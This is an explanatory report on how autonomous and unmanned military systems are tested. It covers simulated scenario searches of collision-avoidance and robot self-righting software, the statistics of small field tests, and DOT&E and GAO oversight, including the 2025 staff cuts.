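To compare ACAS X with TCAS, the researchers ran each encounter twice in parallel, once with each system. They rewarded the algorithm when one system had a near-collision and the other did not. The method suits any software update because it looks for new weaknesses and ignores encounters where both versions fail.

In one encounter that only ACAS X failed, two aircraft were approaching each other in altitude at more than 70 feet per second. At that rate, an aircraft travels at least 350 feet in the five seconds before its pilot reacts. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before they could. It then strengthened the original instructions, which now brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no instruction and there was no near-collision. In other cases, TCAS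 prevented a near-collision by giving instructions earlier. ACAS X often gives them later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

Aircraft using TCAS had near-collisions when it reversed its instructions too late. In one encounter, it gave its first instructions just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, and then reversed them. The pilots responded to each instruction after a delay, so the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change them. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X's better estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed may have helped, but they did not test this separately.

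The searches returned the ten highest-scoring encounters for each start. Of these, 39 were near-collisions with TCAS only and 28 with ACAS X only. Lee and colleagues report this as 39 percent more for TCAS, but encounters from the same start can be nearly identical, so comparing the number of starts, 22 against 10, is fairer. Both pairs of counts are small.

Stronger evidence about overall safety comes from random simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. ACAS X had 17 percent fewer near-collisions than TCAS in a set of 75 million encounters and about 20 percent fewer in the set of nearly 6 million. In a separate set, it alerted about half as many aircraft. But random sampling was much slower at finding near-collisions for engineers to study. In a laptop test with 100 two-aircraft starting conditions, the tree search found more near-collisions as computing time increased, while random sampling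 found none in the same time.

#### Limits of the study

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for certification. The study was not fully independent, because its authors included researchers from both laboratories that developed ACAS X, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory.

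The study didn't include flight tests. Its simulated sensors made no errors, and its simulated pilots always obeyed five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The calculated likelihoods can rank encounters within the model, but they don't give the chance of a near-collision on a real flight. They also leave out the likelihood of the starting positions, and in at least one case the researchers were unsure whether aircraft could get into those positions.

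The results also cannot show how an unmanned aircraft such as Triton would perform with a similar system. The data link may delay a remote pilot's reaction, while automatic software may react sooner. Either change would affect the encounters where timing mattered most. The method would transfer more easily because it does not need internal access to the software. Testers would have to replace the pilot model with the aircraft's actual response, including what it does when the link fails.

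### A bomb-disposal robot that has tipped over

A tracked or wheeled robot that rolls onto its side or back may be useless until it can get up. The Navy sponsors the Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS), a family of bomb-disposal robots that are built to open standards and required to be able to right themselves. In his dissertation, Mullins adapted his search, with support from the laboratory's AEODRS team, to find out whether a robot can push itself upright with its arm from any starting position.

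The study examined the robot's body, not its decision-making software. A robot on the ground rests on one face of the shape it would have if wrapped tightly in plastic. It stays there as long as its center of mass is above that face. When the arm moves, the shape and the center of mass change, and at some point the robot tips onto another face. The simulator checks whether a given combination of arm position and body angle is stable and, if it isn't, calculates where the robot will come to rest.

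The search takes most of its samples near these tipping points. An algorithm then groups connected stable positions and links the groups by the falls that lead from one to another. This produces a map of the moves that lead from a fallen position to an upright one, and the map is small enough to store on the robot. It includes the energy lost in each fall, so a planner can choose a route with gentler impacts.

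RAPT's search formula multiplies disagreement among the nearest runs by distance, so it gives an empty region an estimate of zero if those runs all agree. For the self-righting search, Mullins changed the formula to add the two terms, with a weight for each, so such a region still gets a positive estimate. The search stops when the remaining gaps are smaller than limits set by the user, with a finer limit near the tipping points. This makes it less likely to overlook a small pocket of different results, although it could still miss one smaller than the limit.

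#### Comparison with earlier validated results

Earlier researchers had made self-righting maps for three simple robots by checking a regular grid of positions, and had validated the maps on hardware. The robots had one, two and three joints and could tip only forward or backward. The one-joint robot had an idealized, massless arm. Mullins ran both the grid and his search in simulation for all three robots, with a grid spacing of 1 degree for the one- and two-joint robots and 3 degrees for the three-joint robot.

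Both methods produced the maps that the earlier work had validated, but the search needed only about a tenth as many simulator runs. For the two-joint robot, this cut the total time from 550 seconds to 75. Time fell by less than the number of runs because the search needs extra computation to choose its samples. The search also located the tipping points more precisely, so the planned falls lost less energy.

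This is a stronger check than was possible for the undersea study's million-run mission, because here the right answer was already known. It shows that the search doesn't miss important transitions on simple robots. Mullins did not run new hardware trials, so the evidence that the maps match real robots comes entirely from the earlier work.

#### The AEODRS robot

Mullins then applied the search to a detailed three-dimensional model of the first AEODRS robot, which can roll sideways as well as tip forward. Its arm has two joints at the shoulder and one each at the elbow, wrist and gripper. He found that the shoulder and elbow joints were enough for self-righting, and tested them in combination on level ground.

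| Joints in use | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Shoulder, up and down | The robot could right itself from 78% of positions |
| Shoulder, up and down and side to side | From 100% of positions |
| Both shoulder movements and elbow | From 100% of positions, and from almost all of them with hardly any fall |

In the first two cases, the elbow stayed locked with the arm straight. The results suggest that a robot whose shoulder can no longer turn sideways would be stuck in about a fifth of positions if its elbow were also locked.

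The grid method was too slow to run for comparison here, so Mullins estimated how many runs it would have needed. Each arm position leaves about 200 possible faces for the robot to rest on, and 5-degree spacing gives 36 settings per joint. His formula therefore gives about 9 million runs for three joints and 336 million for four. He estimates that the four-joint grid would take more than a month. The search avoided most of this growth because the wrist and gripper have almost no effect on self-righting. A robot on which every joint mattered would be a harder test of the search.

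The 100 percent figure applies only to the simulated robot. The simulation assumes that the motors can always move the arm between connected stable positions, however much weight they must lift, but Mullins says that torque limits could break this assumption. He also did not model rough ground or fast arm swings, and such swings might save a robot that slow movements cannot. A test on the real robot could start with the tipping points that need the most torque, because the model is most likely to be wrong there.

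## How much can tests of this size establish?

A simulator can run a mission a million times, but field tests of unmanned systems usually include a few dozen flights or missions at most. Even if every trial succeeds, the system's true failure rate could be high.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every mission, and no mission affects another. The chance of completing *n* missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that reasonably fits a perfect record, statisticians set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

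(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes 12 missions without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about 22 percent, which is 1 minus the twelfth root of 0.05 (0.779). If the true failure rate were higher than that, a perfect record would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

The table applies the formula to the number of trials in real tests. The perfect records are invented for illustration, and most of these systems broke down during testing.

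| Test | Trials | Upper limit if none had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Triton, second operational assessment | 5 flights | 45% |
| Knifefish, 2019 assessment | 12 missions | 22% |
| Global Hawk, initial operational test | 18 flights | 15% |
| Keyport trial, as planned | 24 runs | 12% |
| Fire Scout, initial operational test | 35 flights | 8% |
| Blackjack, initial operational test | 38 flights | 8% |

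Testers need 59 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 5 percent. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of passing. If testers allow one failure, they need 93 trials to support the same claim, but that system's chance of passing rises to 76 percent.

If failures occur at a constant rate and a system runs for *T* hours without one, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its mean time between failures is about *T*/3. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2015 that 27 percent of programs had operational tests shorter than their required time between failures. Even with no failures, a test as long as the required time could show with 95 percent confidence only that the system achieves about a third of the requirement.

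Some requirements are too demanding for any field test to verify. The Littoral Combat Ship was required to have an 80 percent chance of completing a 720-hour mission without a critical failure. At a constant failure rate, this corresponds to an average of about 3,200 hours between failures. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take some 9,700 hours without a failure, or more than 13 months of continuous running. DOT&E called the requirement nearly impossible to test and estimated the ship's reliability from its critical subsystems instead.

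These limits also apply only to the conditions that testers tried.

### Comparing two conditions

In an invented example, a mine hunter succeeds on all six missions over sand and on two of six over rock. The Knifefish assessment also had six missions in each of two areas. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of results at least this much worse over rock if the seabed made no difference. Four failures can fall among 12 missions in 495 ways, and in 15 of them all four fall on the rock missions. The probability is 15/495, or 0.03, below the customary threshold of 0.05.

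If the vehicle had succeeded on three rock missions instead of two, its three failures could have been distributed among the missions in 220 ways, 20 of them entirely on rock. The probability of all three falling on rock by chance would then be 0.09, so a drop from 100 percent to 50 percent would miss the threshold. These one-sided probabilities are appropriate only if the testers predicted before the tests that rock would be harder. Without that prediction the probabilities double, and even six successes against two gives 0.06.

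A real difference of this kind would usually go undetected. If the true success rates were 90 percent over sand and 50 percent over rock, six missions on each would produce a one-sided p-value below 0.05 only about 22 percent of the time. Splitting the missions among more conditions makes a difference even harder to detect. With three missions in each of two conditions, the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, and it requires three successes in one condition and none in the other.

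The National Research Council's 2004 report *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* describes the same problem in a large program, the Army's plan to test the Stryker, a crewed armored vehicle. The panel concluded that the planned number of trials could not support standard statistical tests on whether to begin full production. It suspected that this was true of most major weapon programs.

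### Many targets in one mission

Testers can lay many mines in one field, so a mission may produce 20 results instead of one. But those results are not independent, because they share the same water, crew, sonar settings and vehicle. If the current is strong that day, for example, it may cause the vehicle to miss several mines.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

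Here *m* is the number of targets per mission, and the correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a mission are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than results from different missions, and 1 when every target in a mission gives the same result. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

Take an illustrative test with 12 missions and 20 targets on each, for 240 results:

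| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 83 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 |

If the vehicle detected 90 percent of the targets, a calculation that ignored correlation within missions would give a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about 10 points. Using 40 targets per mission would only raise the equivalent number of independent trials from 36 to 38, and no number of targets could raise it above 40. Running 24 missions with 20 targets each would raise it to 72.

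The correlation among results from the same mission is hard to know in advance, and 12 missions give only a rough estimate of it. Readers can't estimate it when a report gives only totals. Analysts checked 1,138 Global Hawk images for useful detail, for example, but the images came from only 18 flights, so they amount to fewer than 1,138 independent trials.

Including different targets in the same mission can help testers compare them. If testers lay moored and bottom mines in the same field, the day's weather affects both, so its effect largely cancels out in the comparison. This does not help testers compare seabeds, because the seabed usually stays the same throughout a mission.

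### Why a search result is not a failure rate

Scenario searches produce plenty of runs, but because the algorithm goes looking for trouble, the share that fail is not a failure rate. Engineers can sometimes recover a failure rate by reweighting, which statisticians call importance sampling. Each run gets a weight equal to the probability of meeting that scenario in service divided by the probability that the search would choose it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. In this invented example, a search makes 1,000 runs:

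| Scenario | Share of missions in service | Runs | Failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier across the route | 2% | 600 | 240 | 0.02 / 0.6 = 0.033 |
| Open water | 98% | 400 | 4 | 0.98 / 0.4 = 2.45 |

The vehicle failed in 24.4 percent of the runs. After reweighting, the estimated failure rate in service is (240 × 0.033 + 4 × 2.45) / 1,000, or 1.8 percent. More than half of that estimate comes from the four failures in open water, and one more such failure would raise it to 2.0 percent. The calculation assumes that within each group, the search picked scenarios in the same proportions as they occur in service. If the search concentrated on boundaries instead, engineers would have to weight individual scenarios.

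Estimating a failure rate in service requires knowing how likely each scenario is. Civil aviation has radar records of ordinary traffic, but nobody has comparable data on where an enemy will lay mines. In the example, if barriers crossed 10 percent of routes instead of 2 percent, the failure rate estimated from the same runs would be 4.9 percent. An opponent who learned about the weakness might also create such scenarios on purpose.

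Engineers also need to know the probability that the search would choose each scenario, and that probability must be above zero wherever a failure could occur. RAPT, the Johns Hopkins tool, makes this difficult because its choices depend on earlier runs, so the probabilities change with every batch. It can also skip regions where the early runs all had the same outcome, and weighting the results cannot correct for a region the search never visits.

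A simpler way to estimate a failure rate is to run a separate random sample, with scenarios drawn in proportion to how often they should occur. This takes many runs when failures are rare. For example, showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without one. Either method gives the failure rate of the simulated vehicle. The real vehicle's rate may differ, as the displaced boundaries in the Keyport trial suggest.

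### Measuring time or distance instead of success

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that supports DOT&E, has promoted several ways to learn more from small tests. The simplest is to replace a pass/fail result with a measurement. *Censored Data Analysis* (Lillard 2013) uses the example of an aircraft that must find a target during about six hours on station. It found the target in seven of ten runs. A system with a 50 percent chance of success would do at least that well 17 percent of the time, so the pass/fail results give roughly 82 percent confidence that this aircraft's chance of success is above 50 percent.

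The runs also produced detection times, ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 hours. The three misses are informative too, because each means that detection would have taken longer than the run lasted. Analysts call such results censored. Here they assume that detection times follow a log-normal distribution and choose the one that makes all ten results most likely. Each detection contributes the probability density at its time, and each miss contributes the probability of a time longer than the run. The fitted distribution then gives the probability of detection within six hours. With the same ten runs, this method raises confidence to 93 percent and narrows the confidence interval by 16 percent.

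The saving is larger when testers want to compare conditions. Lillard calculated the total number of runs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at 90 percent confidence:

| Difference in detection probability | Pass/fail results | Detection times |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 44 | 24 |
| 30 points | 74 | 38 |
| 20 points | 166 | 98 |

Another of Lillard's examples has 16 runs, four for each combination of two locations and two target speeds. The pass/fail results could not show which condition mattered, and testers would probably have reported only the total, 11 successes in 16. The detection times showed that the system did poorly against slow targets at the second location and exceeded its requirement in the other three conditions.

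The method depends on choosing a suitable curve, which is hard to check with ten results. Lillard also warns that in small tests with many misses, the analysis finds differences that don't exist more often than its stated confidence implies. Testers should measure this error by simulation beforehand. Some tasks also have no obvious continuous measure. Distance works well for detecting a mine, but mistaking a shovel for a rifle is an error with no obvious distance to record.

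### Borrowing data from earlier tests

Operational tests follow months or years of developmental testing, but analysts usually leave out the earlier data. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman write in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that nearly every published reliability analysis of a major weapon uses only the last test phase. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues used the Stryker's 2003 tests in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* to show what the earlier data could add.

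The Stryker family was supposed to average 1,000 miles between system aborts (failures that take a vehicle out of service). In operational testing, the commander's version drove 8,494 miles with one abort. That gives an estimated average of 8,494 miles between aborts, with a 95 percent interval from 1,525 to 335,495. In developmental testing, the same version had 11 aborts in 24,160 miles, an average of about 2,200. The design changed little between the two tests, so a fourfold improvement was very unlikely.

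Dickinson and colleagues used a Bayesian model to combine the data. Such a model starts from a distribution of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with test results. The model gave each version its own reliability but treated the versions as related, since they share a chassis. It also assumed that moving from developmental to operational testing multiplied every version's reliability by the same factor, estimated at 0.83 (95 percent interval 0.53 to 1.26). The table compares average miles between aborts in operational conditions, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

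| Stryker version | Aborts and miles in operational test | Operational data alone | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 1 in 8,494 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 in 1,967 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751–7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 35 in 29,982 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer squad vehicle | 13 in 3,771 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |

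Combining the data replaced an implausible estimate for the commander's vehicle with a reasonable one that had a far narrower interval. The medical version had no developmental data, so its estimate comes mostly from the other vehicles.

In the last two rows, combining the data moved the infantry carrier's estimate from below the requirement to above it, although the interval still includes 1,000. It also doubled the engineer vehicle's estimate, putting it above the upper limit from the operational test. By simple division, reliability fell 60 percent between the two phases for the engineer vehicle and 46 percent for the infantry carrier, far more than the 17 percent that the model applied to every version. Part of the increase in the estimates may come from a change of model, because the combined analysis allowed the failure rate to vary with mileage and the operational one did not. Even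 so, the combined estimates alone make both vehicles look more reliable than soldiers' experience in the test justified.

The National Research Council's *Examples of Combining Information* explains that pooling samples assumes their origin makes no difference, and that checks of this assumption can miss moderate differences when the samples are small. Small samples are also the ones testers are most tempted to pool. In unmanned systems, the differences can be large, as they were between the Remote Minehunting System's contractor trials and its later tests at sea. Software also changes between test phases, so the earlier data may come from a different version.

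The prior can outweigh the test results. In the National Research Council's example, experts put a system's failure probability at around 5 percent, and their estimate is given the same weight as two failures in 40 earlier trials. If the system then goes through 20 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure probability is about 8 percent, compared with 14 percent from the trials alone. If it fails 10 of the 20, the combined estimate is 20 percent, although the system failed half the time. The panel concluded that in that case the experts' opinion was probably wrong and testers should re-examine how they obtained it.

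A model's assumptions can also determine its result. Fronczyk and colleagues analyzed an imaginary family of four vehicles over three test phases, using a model that assumed reliability must improve after each round of repairs. This model showed improvement in all four vehicles, while the conventional analysis showed it in two. They acknowledge that testers need to check how much such assumptions influence the result. Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) made this check for several ways of combining the Stryker data in *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*. They concluded that the approach is promising but that defensible results require careful, justifiable assumptions.

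DOT&E accepts these methods with conditions. Its fiscal 2015 report says that analysts must account for differences between test environments and not simply add developmental data to operational data. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, a guide for test planners, tells them to give less weight to less relevant earlier data, avoid priors so strong that the operational test data barely affect the conclusions, and check how the conclusions change under different priors.

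Using earlier data to plan an operational test is less risky than using it to judge the system. The National Research Council gives the example of a Stryker test with four factors at two levels each: type of mission, intensity of combat, terrain and which companies took part. A full design needs 16 runs. If earlier experience shows that the choice of companies doesn't change the effects of the other three factors, eight runs are enough to estimate how those three interact. If that assumption is wrong, the eight runs will mix the companies' effects with those of the other factors, but every result will still come from soldiers using the vehicle in the field.

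## What have reviewers said about the testing of autonomy across programs?

Some problems, such as a shortage of test ranges or a class of vehicles that nobody has evaluated, show up only when a reviewer looks at many programs at once. DOT&E takes this wider view in its annual reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed the Navy's unmanned craft and DOT&E itself. DOT&E and GAO have both published far more about what testers lack than about how well autonomous software performs.

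### DOT&E's AI manual and the gaps it names

In December 2024 DOT&E issued a new instruction on operational testing and five manuals to go with it. One was the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) calls a starting point for developing good practice. Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, wrote in the introduction that dedicated operational tests alone cannot deal with the complexity of software and AI models.

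He proposed gathering evidence over a system's whole life. Testers would join a program at its start, use data from earlier tests and military exercises, and continue testing after the system enters service, because its software will keep changing. Developers would build in instruments to record the data that testers need. But earlier data can make a system look better than it is, as data from the contractor's trials of the Remote Minehunting System did.

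In its fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, DOT&E went further, saying it wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. It also plans to overhaul test policy and manuals, 15 months after it issued the new set.

The same report lists unmanned systems among the areas the Pentagon cannot yet test adequately. DOT&E wants ranges where several unmanned vehicles can operate together safely, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments that record the vehicles' effect on a mission. Existing ranges restrict such work. The minesweeping boat's 2019 assessment, for example, was subject to a ban on night runs.

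DOT&E also wants what it calls a synthetic range, where a vehicle's actual computer or software runs in a simulated environment. Scenario searches need such a facility, and its value depends on an accurate simulation, as the wrong tide data in the Keyport trial showed. DOT&E wants testers to check simulations against live data, but it says rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies.

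Even a good test range covers only some climates. DOT&E often approves test plans with conditions, and one common reason is that the plans cover too little of the operating environment, including the Arctic and the tropics. This gap may matter more for recognition software than for most equipment, because the radar networks lost so much accuracy in new kinds of scene.

DOT&E does not estimate how many tests of unmanned systems these gaps have weakened. Its reasons for finding some testing inadequate or only partly adequate cover weapons of every kind. Two of those reasons have also come up with unmanned aircraft. The services fielded some systems before any operational test, as the Navy did with newer versions of Triton, and tested others in a form that differed from the one they would field, as with the MQ-25 prototype.

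The report's coverage of unmanned systems is also thin. Three of its program entries cover unmanned aircraft: Triton, the MQ-25, and a family of Army drones that launch from other aircraft. It covers the mine-clearing craft in the Littoral Combat Ship's entry. It has no entry for the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel or the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, which GAO describes as the Navy's largest unmanned maritime efforts. DOT&E may still be overseeing them, since it does not write about every program it oversees each year.

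### GAO's reviews of the Navy's unmanned craft

GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) examined four Navy efforts to build prototypes of medium and large unmanned vessels. The Navy expected to spend $4.3 billion on 21 vehicles over five years, but it had not established criteria for evaluating the prototypes. Without such criteria, the Navy can collect plenty of data in sea trials and still be unable to tell whether a vessel is ready.

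The Navy agreed that it needed criteria but said it already had them, in the form of "knowledge points" that would guide its decisions. GAO had reviewed these and found them "vague and subjective". GAO pointed out that Pentagon guidance calls for milestones and metrics and that the programs were still late in moving to their next phase.

By September 2024 the Navy had not fully carried out any of GAO's seven recommendations. It had partly addressed one by assessing how mature the technology was for some prototypes. GAO withdrew another because unmanned technology had spread beyond the offices that recommendation covered. The other five remained open. One was to set metrics for the unmanned fleet's overall performance, which the Navy still lacked although it was buying and testing more vehicles. Another was to use prototype trials to work out how to certify unmanned vessels, which the Navy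 said it was doing.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines why so few of the Navy's robotic projects become acquisition programs. GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and blamed turnover among senior leaders, competition for money with ships and aircraft, and requirements that the Navy fixed too early. It found that increased experimentation was helping the Navy refine its requirements and its ideas about how to use the vehicles. The public version does not describe what those experiments revealed about the software. The Navy agreed orally with GAO's three recommendations, all about management, and in 2025 it put the purchase of robotic systems under one executive.

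Another GAO review covers operational testing in Navy shipbuilding, mostly of crewed vessels. The Navy agreed with GAO's recommendation to create a single investment plan for digital test infrastructure, but rejected a recommendation to consistently include representatives of warfighting units in test planning. The dispute also matters for unmanned craft, because a vehicle's future users may know which conditions a test plan has left out.

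### Classified and controlled results

DOT&E can report its findings in three forms. A classified report goes to officials with security clearances and may contain detection rates and the threats a system missed. A controlled report is unclassified, but the Pentagon limits who may receive it. The public version often includes the verdict and the reliability figures but omits how well the system performed its mission.

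Knifefish is an example of the first limit. The full results of its 2019 assessment are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vehicle found nearly all the mines in the test areas or only half of them.

Only the controlled edition disclosed the large gap in the minesweeping boat's test data. According to Inside Defense, that edition also reported that problems with the boat and with the ship's launch and recovery systems had degraded missions.

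GAO's reports face similar restrictions. GAO finished its robotic systems review as a secret report in March 2025 and published a version without the classified details 15 months later. By then, the Navy had reorganized the offices GAO criticized. The shipbuilding review is also the public version of a sensitive report from September 2025.

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports, the public's main source on these tests, to a site that requires a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the attacks of September 2001, but gave news organizations printed copies.

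The Project on Government Oversight argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the director to give Congress an unclassified annual report with no controls on its distribution, and the other requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. The group found on 17 August that many of the files were still available to anyone who knew their web addresses, and it has republished them.

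The Pentagon's concern is reasonable in principle, because a list of every sensor's weaknesses is more useful to an enemy than any one entry. But officials had already removed the classified and controlled findings from these editions, and copies have circulated for years, so taking down the old reports protects little. Restricting new ones would have a larger effect, since researchers could no longer follow a program such as Triton from one year to the next. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported at the end of August that the access card was still required.

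### The 2025 staff cut

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one senior executive. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year. He gave officials seven days to issue dismissal notices and end the office's contractor support. He also appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

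Published counts of the staff before the order differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing GAO, gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. A GAO table lists 89 authorized civilian positions. The order cut between 63 and 76 percent of the civilians, depending on the starting figure.

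GAO's table also shows where the office has since regained positions, which the press accounts leave out:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
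| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the space and cyber groups had 75 percent of their earlier positions, while the air, naval and land groups, which would oversee most unmanned vehicles, had 40 percent.

The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. There were about three programs per authorized civilian position before the cut and nearly six just after it. With 45 positions and the same list, there would be just under four. These averages include administrators, so the people who assess programs have more than that.

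The shorter list somewhat exaggerates the loss of oversight, because DOT&E merged some entries and removed others after the services canceled the programs. But the office also removed programs that it decided it no longer needed to watch, and critics object most to those removals. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* points out that the office dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

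GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but staff told its auditors that the loss of people and expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. When the support contracts ended, staff also lost access for about two months to test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses stores for the Pentagon. GAO suggested that Congress and the Pentagon consider whether the department needs its own data repository.

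In a letter published in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They wrote that the Pentagon had not produced the analysis behind the order or the study of its effects that Congress had required. A fiscal 2026 law also required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties, and the lawmakers argued that the Pentagon was not complying.

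The March 2026 annual report says little about the effect of the cut. It covers the year that ended in September 2025, and the order came almost eight months into that year. The share of tests that DOT&E judged adequate was similar to that of the previous nine years. The program chapters shrank from about 350 pages to about 265, a drop roughly in line with the shortening of the list but smaller than the drop in staff. DOT&E says only that it plans to study the effect of recent reductions in the Pentagon's test workforce.

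Later adequacy figures may not settle the matter either, because DOT&E's own staff make these judgments, and an overworked reviewer may miss a flaw that makes a test inadequate. A high share of adequate tests could then mean good testing or weak scrutiny. Better evidence would come from faults that appear in service after DOT&E has passed a system, or from a second team that grades a sample of the same tests.

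### The dispute over speed and rigor

People who want faster fielding argue that reviewers ask for more evidence than a rapidly changing program can produce. The reviewers themselves provide the best support for this argument. In its 2026 review, GAO writes that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have shown that robotic systems are disrupting naval warfare, and that commercial firms develop these systems far faster than the Navy develops its traditional platforms. The Navy fixed the requirements for its two largest unmanned vessels early, and both programs had the kinds of problems that GAO associates with long schedules and less relevant products. In its fiscal 2024 introduction, DOT&E accepts that the test workforce cannot keep growing to match the need.

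The number of trials required also supports the argument. A team that could run 12 missions a month would need about five months to complete the 59 failure-free trials that show a failure rate below 5 percent. If developers updated the software monthly, it would change several times before the trials ended. Testers could carry over some of the evidence from earlier versions only if they knew that the updates had not affected the behavior being tested.

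Small, cheap drones also justify a lower standard of proof, because a commander who loses one in five on the way to a target may send more. This reasoning does not apply to a vehicle that searches for mines, since any mine it misses endangers the ship that follows.

In the larger programs, though, operational testing has rarely delayed fielding. The Navy declared Triton, Fire Scout and the mine-clearing package ready for use before DOT&E had delivered a full evaluation of any of them. GAO did not list operational testing as a cause in its public explanation for the Navy's slow progress with robotic systems.

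GAO also disputes that rigor and speed conflict. It says that leading companies design, validate and deliver products in repeated cycles, changing the requirements as they learn what works. In a December 2025 report that Warren and Norcross quote, GAO found that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapon spending largely omitted leading practices such as involving testers early. The lawmakers say that by August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of the report's 13 recommendations.

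Scenario searches could help here, because engineers can repeat them in simulation for each new version of the software. Stankiewicz's comparison of two versions of a boat's route planner is a small example. Live trials could then focus on the scenarios where the new version behaves differently. This would save time only if the simulator were reliable, and DOT&E and GAO say the Pentagon still has to invest in simulation and digital test tools.

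The dispute is sharpest over the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototyping and fielding that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 were on the oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, though GAO does not report this as an established practice.
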